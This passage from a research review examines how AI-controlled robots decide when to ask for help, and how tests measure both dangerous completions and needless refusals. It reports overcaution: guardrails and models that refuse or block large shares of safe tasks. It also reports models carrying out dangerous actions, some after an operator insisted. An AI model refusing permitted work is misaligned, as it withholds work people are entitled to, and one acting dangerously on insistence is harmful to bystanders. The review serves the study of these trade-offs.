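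*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the price of a question into a fee for submitting it, a fee for the answer, and a cost for each period of delay. It studies software agents that can search for an answer themselves before or after asking. While an agent waits for someone who is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if:

cost of a search < chance it succeeds × (answer fee + expected cost of waiting)

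A robot could use the same rule to decide whether to look again from another angle. If asking would cost 20 cents, 8 for the answer and 12 for the wait, then a look with a one in four chance of settling the matter is worth up to 5 cents. That chance should fall with each failed look, because a VLM's misses tend to repeat.

The cost of asking a question can also change over time. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost is highest immediately after the robot asks a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from interrupting repeatedly. The robot compares this cost with its uncertainty, measured as entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

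Entropy suits the paper's purpose of working out what a person wants, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to ask about hazards because it ignores consequences. Entropy is 0.69 when the chance of a hazard is 50% and 0.06 when the chance is 1%, yet at R = 50 and h = 0.2 both cases justify a question. A robot using an entropy rule would also ask which of two mugs to fetch as readily as whether a child is under the arm, if it were equally uncertain about both.

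*PACT* (2026) does include consequences. In one version, the robot asks when the model's estimated probability of needing to ask exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, which corresponds to the lower threshold, h/R. However, this version also uses both costs to train the model that estimates the probability. This can count the costs twice and make the robot ask too often, as with the weighted training described earlier.

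### Asking when more than one answer remains

Several robots decide when to ask without using any prices. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the best-known method, KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan their next step:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
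3. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off from 400 labelled examples. Every option above the cut-off goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. If both stay in the set, the robot asks which one the person means. If only the metal bowl stays, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

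The user chooses a success target, such as 75%, and calibration ensures that the set contains the right option in at least that share of tasks. To extend this guarantee to completed tasks, Ren and colleagues assume that the helper always picks the right option when the set contains it and otherwise stops the robot. They also assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. For a robot looking for hazards, the assumption about the text is the most doubtful because it excludes VLM errors.

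In one hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were in the prompt. With a target of 75%, the arm completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. The share of trials is higher because each trial offers several chances to ask. If the arm had an independent 58% chance of asking at each of three steps, it would ask at least once in about 93% of trials.

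A second test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The robot asked in 67% of tasks. It chose a correct plan in 87% of all tasks but completed only 76%, because it could not always carry out the plan.

The researchers also replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot. KnowNo still met the target, but the help rate rose to 86%. The guarantee holds for a weak model because the robot asks more questions.

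### Limiting errors and questions together

Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, let the user limit the help rate as well. Their method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), adjusts both the cut-off for the prediction set and the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its probabilities more or less extreme. It tests combinations of the two on 400 calibration examples and keeps those that meet both limits with 99% confidence.

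Sometimes no combination meets the limits. In simulation, the number of valid combinations fell to zero as the researchers tightened both limits. The five-band example has the same problem even with a perfect helper. Suppose an operator wants at most one missed hazard, 50 spurious constraints and 300 questions a day. To miss only one hazard, the robot must constrain or ask about everything in bands 1 to 4. It can constrain bands 1 and 2, which uses up the 50 spurious constraints, but it must then ask 307 questions about bands 3 and 4. The operator has to relax one of the limits, improve the VLM or keep the robot out of service.

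RCIP also avoids questions whose answers would make no difference. If a robot can't tell whether a person is sorting by "vegetables" or "produce", but the item goes in the same bin either way, it doesn't ask. A safety filter could likewise skip asking whether the object under a cup of water is a laptop or a tablet if both require the same detour.

The table compares RCIP with KnowNo, at an error limit of 15% in the two simulations and 25% on the two real robots.

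| Test | RCIP: success | RCIP: tasks with a question | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: tasks with a question | Success without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles in narrow hallways (simulation) | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Following a person around a house (simulation) | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting household objects (robot arm) | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

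In the hallways, RCIP halved the help rate with almost the same success rate. In the house it asked no questions, so people's answers can't explain its advantage over the robot that never asked. On real robots it reduced the help rate by much less, and people still had to help with at least 85% of tasks.

Better predictions reduced requests for help more than better calibration did. When Lidard and colleagues replaced the hallway predictor with a better one, RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4%, and with the best one it fell to zero. Success did not drop in either case.

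For tasks with several steps, the guaranteed limit on questions is the chosen limit plus the error limit, because a wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike those in the calibration data, where the calibrated help rate no longer applies. With an error limit of 15%, an operator who wants questions in no more than 30% of tasks has to calibrate for questions in 15%.

### Needless questions and necessary ones

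A help rate doesn't show whether the questions were useful. A robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction, so a low rate may mean it is guessing. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore measured three kinds of error separately: asking about a clear task, acting without asking and getting it wrong, and asking the wrong question. A robot makes the third error if it is told to fetch a soda and asks whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple.

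Their method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. People mark the valid options for 400 tasks, and the model explains why they are valid. For each new task, the software finds the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The researchers then apply conformal prediction, as KnowNo does.

They tested both methods with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, with a success target of 85%. Some of the tasks involved hazards, such as metal in a microwave.

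| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning | Introspective planning without calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Tasks with a question | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear tasks with a needless question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when acting without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Introspective planning eliminated most of the needless questions, but the unsafe rate rose from 1.0% to 1.5%. That is three unsafe tasks instead of two, so the rise could easily be chance. The test is too small to show whether asking less made the robot more dangerous.

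The last column is less expected, because the model did better on every error measure when it simply listed the options it classified as valid, with no conformal cut-off. But that version has no guarantee, and an operator can't choose its error rate.

All these results come from older models. KnowNo used PaLM 2, from 2023, RCIP's object-sorting test used an April 2024 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo dates from late 2023. Current models would probably ask fewer needless questions, but they still could not resolve an ambiguous instruction without asking. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would ask in an ordinary kitchen.

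### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any step a person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their system, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, uses a calibrated VLM to check a robot arm's movements in advance:

1. A control model proposes ten possible movements.
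2. A world model, which predicts what the cameras would see, works out the result of each one.
3. A VLM describes each result in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".
4. A second VLM estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".
5. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely options.

If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls. A takeover requires more effort than a clarification because someone has to steer the arm rather than say one sentence.

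The VLM in step 4 was overconfident when the researchers asked it for probabilities directly. They got better results by having it first list what the user might want, estimate the probability of each possibility, and then judge how well each movement would satisfy it. Asking the VLM to reason step by step before answering gave worse results, because it often wrongly identified ambiguity. In some versions, it asked for clarification nearly every time.

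In one test, a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins. Half of the 40 instructions were ambiguous. In the table, a trial counts as correct if the arm succeeded after a clarifying question.

| Version | Correct action | Wrong action | Rightly asked for help | Needlessly asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM without calibration | 26 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Calibrated VLM with clarifying questions | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
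| The same, after further training | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration and questions together reduced wrong actions from ten to three. The researchers then trained the control model on corrections from people who had taken over the arm. Success rose from 75% to 85%, which met the target, but wrong actions doubled from three to six. Instead of stopping for help in cases it previously couldn't handle, the arm now succeeded in some and acted wrongly in others. The success rate alone doesn't reflect the increase in wrong actions, though with 40 trials that increase could be chance.

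With this system, people controlled the arm or answered a question in about 6% of time steps. That compares with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its control model disagreed.

Success was lower on the other tasks, at 72.5% for fitting a block into a hole and 67.5% in a simulation, both below the 85% target. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. Their guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the VLM's descriptions are correct. The hardware tests also used instructions from the same list as the calibration set, according to the appendix of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, so new wording might produce more errors.

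### Help rates for robots that act directly from images

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. Such a robot may choose a new movement many times in one task, so it has many more occasions to ask for help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional model to predict how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold.

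To choose that threshold, they ran complete simulated tasks at each candidate setting and counted the failures. Among the settings that met the failure target, they kept the one with the fewest requests. The least cautious of these settings doesn't necessarily lead to the fewest requests, because each expert action changes the situations the robot meets later.

Across four groups of tasks, the robot asked for help at an average of 21% of decision points with one control model, 33% with another and 49% with a third. It met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, with the model that produced the most requests, the robot asked for help at 66% of decision points and succeeded in 43% of tasks, against a target of 40%.

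Most of the improvement came from asking at the right moments. With the model that asked most often, average success was 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments the system chose. The expert help came from another trained control model, which can respond immediately and indefinitely. A person could hardly supply half of a robot arm's movements on request, so these rates show how much the robot depends on help more than how it would work in practice.

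Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections for the robot to consult later. Over successive rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked less. Each round changed the robot's behaviour, so they had to recalibrate the threshold on new tasks every time.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains a language-model planner to account for the later calibration, so that its prediction sets more often contain a single option. It reports substantially lower help rates than earlier training methods. *INSIGHT* (2025) questions whether conformal prediction suits vision-language-action models, and finds it useful mainly as a baseline. Its most reliable help requests came from a model that tracks how uncertainty changes over time and was trained on detailed labels of when the robot needed help.

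### Why a success target does not limit injuries

KnowNo's guarantee concerns how often the prediction set contains the right answer. Suppose an engineer uses KnowNo to classify hazards, with a cut-off of 15% and only two possible answers, "hazard" and "no hazard". The robot asks when the probabilities of both answers reach the cut-off, so it asks about bands 1 and 2 of the five-band example and goes ahead in the other three.

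The set then contains the right answer in 992 of 1,000 judgments. The eight failures are all missed hazards, so the robot misses 16% of the 50 hazards it meets. With R = 50 and h = 0.2, the misses cost 400 and the 92 questions cost 18.4. The total of 418.4 is higher than the 300 for a robot that never asks but uses the right threshold. The single cut-off causes this by producing an asking range of 15% to 85%, which would be appropriate only if a miss and a spurious constraint were equally bad.

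The success rate also counts all failures equally. In KnowNo's tests, putting a doughnut in the wrong place and putting a metal bowl in the microwave would each count as one failed task. An 85% target permits 15 failures in 100 tasks, and the guarantee is the same whether none or all of them are dangerous. To estimate injuries, an operator would also need to know what share of failures are dangerous and how often those hurt someone. A robot can also injure someone while completing a task, for example by spilling coffee on them while delivering the right cup.

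Calibrating on hazards alone, as Feldman and colleagues did for their drone, avoids this problem. The same method works for a robot that asks for help, but the engineer has to include the helper's answers in the calibration. A miss is then any real hazard left without a constraint, whether the VLM failed to ask about it or the helper wrongly cleared it. In the five-band example at h = 0.2, the robot using the original asking rule misses 2% of hazards if the helper is perfect and 6.9% if the helper overlooks one hazard in 20.

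## Measuring refusals of safe tasks alongside dangerous completions

Calibration covers only one part of a robot, so testers also need to test the finished system on both safe and dangerous tasks. A robot that refuses every request looks perfect if they report only dangerous completions. Researchers call the refusal of a safe task over-refusal.

Testers can separate judgment from skill with matched pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair require the same movements in the same scene, but only one is dangerous. If a robot arm puts a power bank on a tray but will not put it on a stove, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

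### Matched pairs on a real arm

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 51 scenarios of this kind, covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal injury, privacy and property hazards. They trained four vision-language-action models only on demonstrations of safe tasks, then tested them in simulation on ten pairs. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The strongest model, π0, ended up completing 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones.

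The researchers then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations. In these, the arm receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and returns to its starting position before it can do harm. After this training, π0 completed 4% of the dangerous tasks and 36% of the safe ones.

The comparison was repeated with π0 on a real Franka Panda arm, using five groups of tasks. Each group had two safe instructions and one dangerous one, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip carried no current and the cigarette was unlit.

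| Task | Safe success, safe training only | Safe success, with refusals | Dangerous completions, safe training only | Dangerous completions, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
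| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The average safe success rate barely changed, but the individual changes ranged from −7 to +18 points. The two decreases could be due to chance. The 18-point increase is too large for that, so the second round of training probably changed the arm's skill as well as its judgment.

In simulation, most of the remaining dangerous completions were in tasks where safe and dangerous instructions were hard to tell apart, such as handing objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. The real arm's perfect score on the baby task is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with an unfamiliar object.

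### How many trials a small rate needs

The 0.4% is two dangerous completions in 500 trials. At 95% confidence, the true rate for these tasks could be as high as 1.3%. For a single task with no dangerous completions in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

The fall from 39.6% to 0.4% is far too large to be chance, but telling two good systems apart takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 5%, a tester needs about 280 trials per system. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per system.

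Repeating one task many times does not show how the robot handles other hazards. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports 11,480 trials but bases its margins of error on the 11 tasks, because trials of the same task tend to turn out alike. The same reasoning applies to the five groups of tasks on the real arm.

### When clumsiness looks like caution

OpenVLA-OFT, the weakest model in the HazardArena simulations, completed 6% of the dangerous tasks and 7% of the safe ones. π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks and 36% of the safe ones. Both models completed about nine dangerous tasks for every ten safe ones, so OpenVLA-OFT's lower rate of dangerous completions reflects less skill with the arm rather than better judgment.

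To detect this, Chen and colleagues recorded three stages of each trial:

1. Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
2. Commit: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which harm is imminent, such as the edge of a socket.
3. Success: the robot completes the task, which in a dangerous task means completing the hazard.

When told to insert something into an outlet, π0 committed to the action in 80% of trials but succeeded in only 44%. Many of the failures were near misses that would have been accidents with a steadier arm. On the same task, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed much more often (62% against 46%).

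Refusal training reduced π0's average commit rate on dangerous tasks from 61% to 6%, so the arm was turning back early rather than failing at the end.

Clumsiness also makes over-refusal hard to measure. The real arm failed more than half of its safe tasks even before it learned to refuse, so a few needless refusals would be hard to detect from its success rate. The researchers also recorded when the arm never engaged with a task. On safe tasks, how often this happened would be a better measure of over-refusal than the success rate.

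### Guardrails that block safe tasks

Testers can isolate the effect of a guardrail, software that checks a robot's actions before it carries them out, by running the same robot with and without it. *RoboSafe* (2025) does this for five guardrails on simulated household robots controlled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, which has 750 of them in ten hazard categories, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The table averages results across three ways of building the planner.

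| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks executed | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe lowered the robot's completion rate on safe tasks by 72 points and RoboSafe lowered it by seven, although ThinkSafe does nearly as well as RoboSafe in the first column. Poex, which adds safety rules to the prompt, prevented most of the safe tasks and few of the dangerous ones.

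RoboSafe uses a VLM to write each safety check as a short piece of code, such as a test of whether the robot is holding a knife. It also tracks unfinished duties, such as turning off a stove. In a separate test on long tasks that the robot had to complete safely, average success was 8% without a guardrail, 32% with RoboSafe and 4% with ThinkSafe. This kind of score penalises both refusals of safe tasks and dangerous completions, but does not distinguish between them. RoboSafe started with eight examples from SafeAgentBench, so it may do less well on unfamiliar hazards.

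Some papers do not report refusals of safe tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) also uses SafeAgentBench, but its results table has no column for them. Its column for incomplete long tasks could include some needless refusals, mixed with other failures.

Chen and colleagues also tested a VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a guardrail, giving it both the instruction and a camera image. Averaged over the seven types of hazard, it missed 23% of dangerous tasks and blocked 10% of safe ones, but the rates varied widely by type. It caught every fire hazard while blocking a third of the safe tasks in that category, and it missed every property hazard, such as throwing away valuables.

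The image mostly helped prevent needless blocks. In a separate comparison, the VLM missed 8% of dangerous tasks and blocked 25% of safe ones when it had only the text. With the image added, it missed 17% of dangerous tasks and blocked 14% of safe ones.

### Judging one action and planning a whole task

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) created the safe and dangerous cases in *CAPSafe* by changing the properties of objects. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold and dangerous when it is hot. They gave nine language models written descriptions of 500 safe and 500 dangerous actions. Using written descriptions removes camera errors, so a robot that had to see the burner would probably do worse.

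| Model | Dangerous actions judged safe | Safe actions judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 26.9% |

Gemini-3-pro missed the fewest dangers, but it would have stopped more than a fifth of the safe actions. Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy, at 92.6%, and missed ten times as many dangers as Gemini-3-pro.

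CAPSafe also includes 243 longer household tasks, with an average of 12 hazards each. The models wrote a complete plan for each task, and a simulator checked whether the plan achieved the goal and whether it was safe. Every task has at least one safe solution, so this part does not measure whether a model refuses when it should. It also does not count needless refusals separately.

Before the researchers added safety advice, Gemini-3-pro and the much smaller Qwen3-4B each produced a safe plan in 37.45% of tasks. But Gemini-3-pro achieved the goal in 93% of tasks and Qwen3-4B in 30%. The share of tasks that were both successful and safe is a more useful figure. It was 36% for Gemini-3-pro and 12% for Qwen3-4B.

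That combined figure also falls when added caution prevents too many tasks from being completed. When GPT-5-mini had safety guidelines and examples, asking it to review its plan for hazards raised its safety rate from 61% to 70% but lowered its success rate from 80% to 61%. The share of tasks that were both successful and safe fell from 53% to 48%. For Gemini-3-pro, the same review raised that share from 76% to 78%.

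### A planner with no dangerous plans, and the names of its errors

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with formal logic instead of a second language model. In its system, VIRF, a language model writes a plan and a logic program works out the state of the kitchen after each step. If a step breaks a safety rule, the program returns an explanation of why. For example, the planner moves soup to a glass bowl after receiving the explanation that a metal pot in a running microwave can start a fire.

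They tested VIRF on 210 kitchen tasks adapted from SafeAgentBench, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

| Version | Plans with a dangerous action | Dangerous tasks accepted | Safe tasks refused | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reasoning step by step, no logic check | 9.8% | 35.4% | 14.4% | 59.1% |
| Logic check, rejection without explanation | 0% | 15.9% | 33.0% | 63.4% |
| VIRF, rejection with explanation | 0% | 12.1% | 20.2% | 77.3% |

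Explaining each rejection reduced needless refusals by more than a third without allowing any dangerous plans. VIRF still refused more safe tasks than the planner did without a logic check. It also accepted 12.1% of the dangerous tasks, though its final plans for them contained no action that met the test's definition of dangerous.

VIRF produced no dangerous plans, but even if all 210 tasks had produced a plan, the true rate of dangerous plans could be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. The logic program can catch only dangers that its rules describe, and it worked from scene descriptions that a person had corrected. The VLM's own scene descriptions were 76% accurate when the researchers tested them. With a much weaker planner, Qwen-7B, VIRF again produced no dangerous plans, but it refused 97.9% of safe tasks and completed none.

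These results are easy to misread because VIRF's evaluation calls accepting a dangerous task a false positive and refusing a safe one a false negative, while HazardArena uses the terms the other way round. VIRF accepts 12.1% of dangerous tasks and refuses 20.2% of safe ones, but a reader who assumed HazardArena's definitions would swap the two figures. The VIRF paper is also inconsistent, as its discussion of cameras uses "false negative" for an overlooked hazard. RoboSafe's results can be misread for a different reason. It reports an "execution success rate" for both kinds of task, but the rate should be low for dangerous tasks and high for safe ones.

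### Results for newer models

Alt tested six recent models as controllers of a simulated arm. Each of the 11 dangerous tasks had a harmless version. For example, one dangerous task was to put a knife in a child's toy box, and the harmless version replaced the knife with a wooden spoon.

No model did well at both avoiding dangerous actions and finishing harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra carried out at most 10% of the dangerous tasks but left 20% and 28% of the harmless ones unfinished. Claude Fable 5.2 left only about a tenth of the harmless tasks unfinished, but it acted dangerously in about a quarter of the dangerous trials, nearly always after the operator had insisted. The three open-weight models acted dangerously in 80% to 90% of trials.

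Not all of the unfinished tasks are refusals. In 37% of them, a command to the arm had failed first, and in others the model had stopped to ask a question, such as where to empty a beaker. A tester should count those questions in the help rate, not as refusals.

Ten of the tasks had a third version that the robot could complete safely in another way, such as by putting the knife on a clear strip of worktop. The two GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of these trials. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe alternative in 53% and acted dangerously in 3%. A test with only clearly safe and clearly dangerous tasks would not reveal this difference.

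Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, found similar caution when they showed models 1,092 tasks, each with a single generated image. Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot to proceed in 4.6% of the cases that called for intervention. It intervened needlessly in 49.2% of the cases where the robot could safely proceed, counting questions and precautions as well as refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.5% and 41.7%. A smaller model, MiMo-Embodied-7B, intervened needlessly in only 1.5% of safe cases, but told the robot to proceed in 66.1% of the cases that called for intervention.

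### From a balanced benchmark to ordinary use

Half the actions in CAPSafe are dangerous, but a household robot may receive very few dangerous requests. The share of refusals that are needless depends on this prevalence as well as on the two error rates:

needless share = (safe requests × spurious rate) / (safe requests × spurious rate + dangerous requests × (1 − miss rate))

Suppose a robot receives 10,000 requests and has the same miss rate (0.8%) and spurious rate (22.7%) as Gemini-3-pro in CAPSafe.

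| | 50% of requests dangerous | 1% of requests dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 4,960 | 99 |
| Safe requests refused | 1,135 | 2,247 |
| Share of refusals that are needless | 19% | 96% |

About four in five of the model's refusals are justified on the benchmark, but only about one in 24 of the same model's refusals is justified in use. For even half of them to be justified at a prevalence of 1%, the spurious rate would have to fall to about 1%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the robot would have to refuse none of 299 safe tasks.

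Prevalence can also change which model is better. Qwen3-32B misses more dangers than Gemini-3-pro but refuses fewer safe actions. On the benchmark, choosing Gemini-3-pro adds about two needless refusals for each miss it avoids, so it is the better choice at any cost ratio R above about 2. At a prevalence of 1%, it adds about 215 needless refusals per miss avoided. For water over a laptop, where R was about 70, Gemini-3-pro would be better on the benchmark, but Qwen3-32B would be better in use at 1% prevalence.

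This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they may not. The safe half of a matched pair closely resembles something dangerous, but many ordinary requests resemble nothing dangerous, so the spurious rate could be lower in daily use than in a benchmark. A tester can check this by adding a random sample of ordinary requests from the place where the robot will work.

### Figures to ask for

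A reviewer deciding whether to approve a robot should ask for:

- the number of different safe and dangerous tasks, and the number of trials of each
- the rate of dangerous completions, with its upper confidence limit, and the rate at which the robot came close to completing a dangerous task
- the rate of refusals on safe tasks, counted separately from questions and from failures of the arm
- the success rate on safe tasks with and without the safeguard
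- both error rates for each type of hazard, with a plain statement of what "positive" means
- the share of tasks completed safely when there is a safe way to do them
- the expected number of needless refusals a day, and per dangerous request stopped, at the prevalence expected in use

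## How people respond to frequent stops and questions

The calculations so far assume that staff behave the same way however often a robot stops or asks a question. If staff start to ignore the robot's warnings, switch off its safety filter or answer its questions without looking, a setting that misses few hazards in a test may miss many in use.

### Alarms that are often false

Psychologists have studied these reactions mainly with alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the chance that an alarm was true, so somebody who expects a quarter of alarms to be true responds to about a quarter of them. The other 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

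Matching, which means responding to the same share of warnings as are correct, could make a cautious robot less safe. Suppose the robot in the five-band example only warns a nurse, who matches and can't tell which warnings are true.

| Robot warns about | Warnings a day | Share that are true | Hazards reported | Hazards the nurse acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 40 | 75% | 30 | 22.5 |
| Bands 1–2 | 92 | 46% | 42 | 19.2 |
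| Bands 1–3 | 197 | 24% | 47 | 11.2 |
| Bands 1–4 | 399 | 12% | 49 | 6.0 |
| All bands | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |

Each extra band makes the robot report more hazards and the nurse act on fewer. This is close to a worst case. A safety filter enforces its constraints without waiting for a nurse, so probability matching, where people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, matters only where staff can dismiss the constraints. Even there, a nurse who can see the floor can check for the hazard instead of guessing.

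Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested people who could check for failures themselves. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure, meaning that the gauge left its safe range. Some students had no help, and the others had an automated aid that spoke a warning and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

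| Aid | Warnings that were true | Time to report a failure | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid never gave a false alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower group was checking the gauge first. Even so, that group agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

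Students with the miss-prone aid compensated better. When the aid missed a failure, they disagreed with it 95% of the time, and overall they did about as well as students without an aid.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alarm system's alerts call for, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while there is no alert. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both, although in theory false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure still watched the gauge, and steered worse, while the aid was silent. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have led the students to distrust the aid altogether.

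Later studies also found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. The results for misses are less consistent. Some experiments found that misses reduce only reliance, and at least one found that they also reduce compliance, though by less.

The experiment doesn't show that a robot's misses do less harm than its false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had answered correctly. A nurse isn't told when a robot overlooks a wet floor around the corner. On the other hand, more than half of the faulty aid's warnings were correct, compared with 24% for a robot that acts on bands 1 to 3, so hospital staff might lose confidence faster than the students did.

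### Switching the safeguard off

Factory workers who find a safeguard annoying sometimes disable it. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a project on this by Germany's accident insurers, who collected 940 questionnaires from safety experts. The experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23%.

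Inspectors also documented 202 actual cases of workers disabling devices, often while setting up a machine or clearing a fault. On some machines, workers had no other way to do the job. The workers rated the resulting danger much lower than the inspectors did.

A newer survey suggests that the problem persists. Between 2020 and 2022, the insurers' research institute, IFA, questioned 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines (10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks), according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%.

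These numbers can't show whether disabling safeguards has become less common since 2006, because the older study counted devices and the newer one counted machines. Both rely on estimates, and the newer survey recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media. Of those who answered, 57% thought the practice had declined over ten years and 18.5% thought it had grown. About a quarter knew of an accident caused by a disabled safeguard in their own company or one they supervised. EUROGIP's *Handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) puts the number of such injuries in Germany at roughly 10,000 a year.

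The survey offers some evidence that workers disable protective devices partly because the devices get in their way. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently disable movable guards, which someone has to open and close. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, and DGUV's explanation is that these hinder work less. Troubleshooting was the task respondents named most often, at 63%. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, goes further, stating that workers disable a device only if its presence, or how or how often they have to operate it, gets in their way.

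Frequent machine faults also encourage bypassing, because they give workers more reasons to intervene. DGUV warns that workers may leave a bypass in place after the rare job that prompted it. In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents reported disabled safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were twice as likely to know of an accident.

None of this evidence separates needless stops from necessary ones. A guard that correctly keeps a machine from running while somebody reaches inside also slows production, and workers disable such guards too. Spurious constraints are one kind of obstruction, though they are particularly hard to justify to the people they delay.

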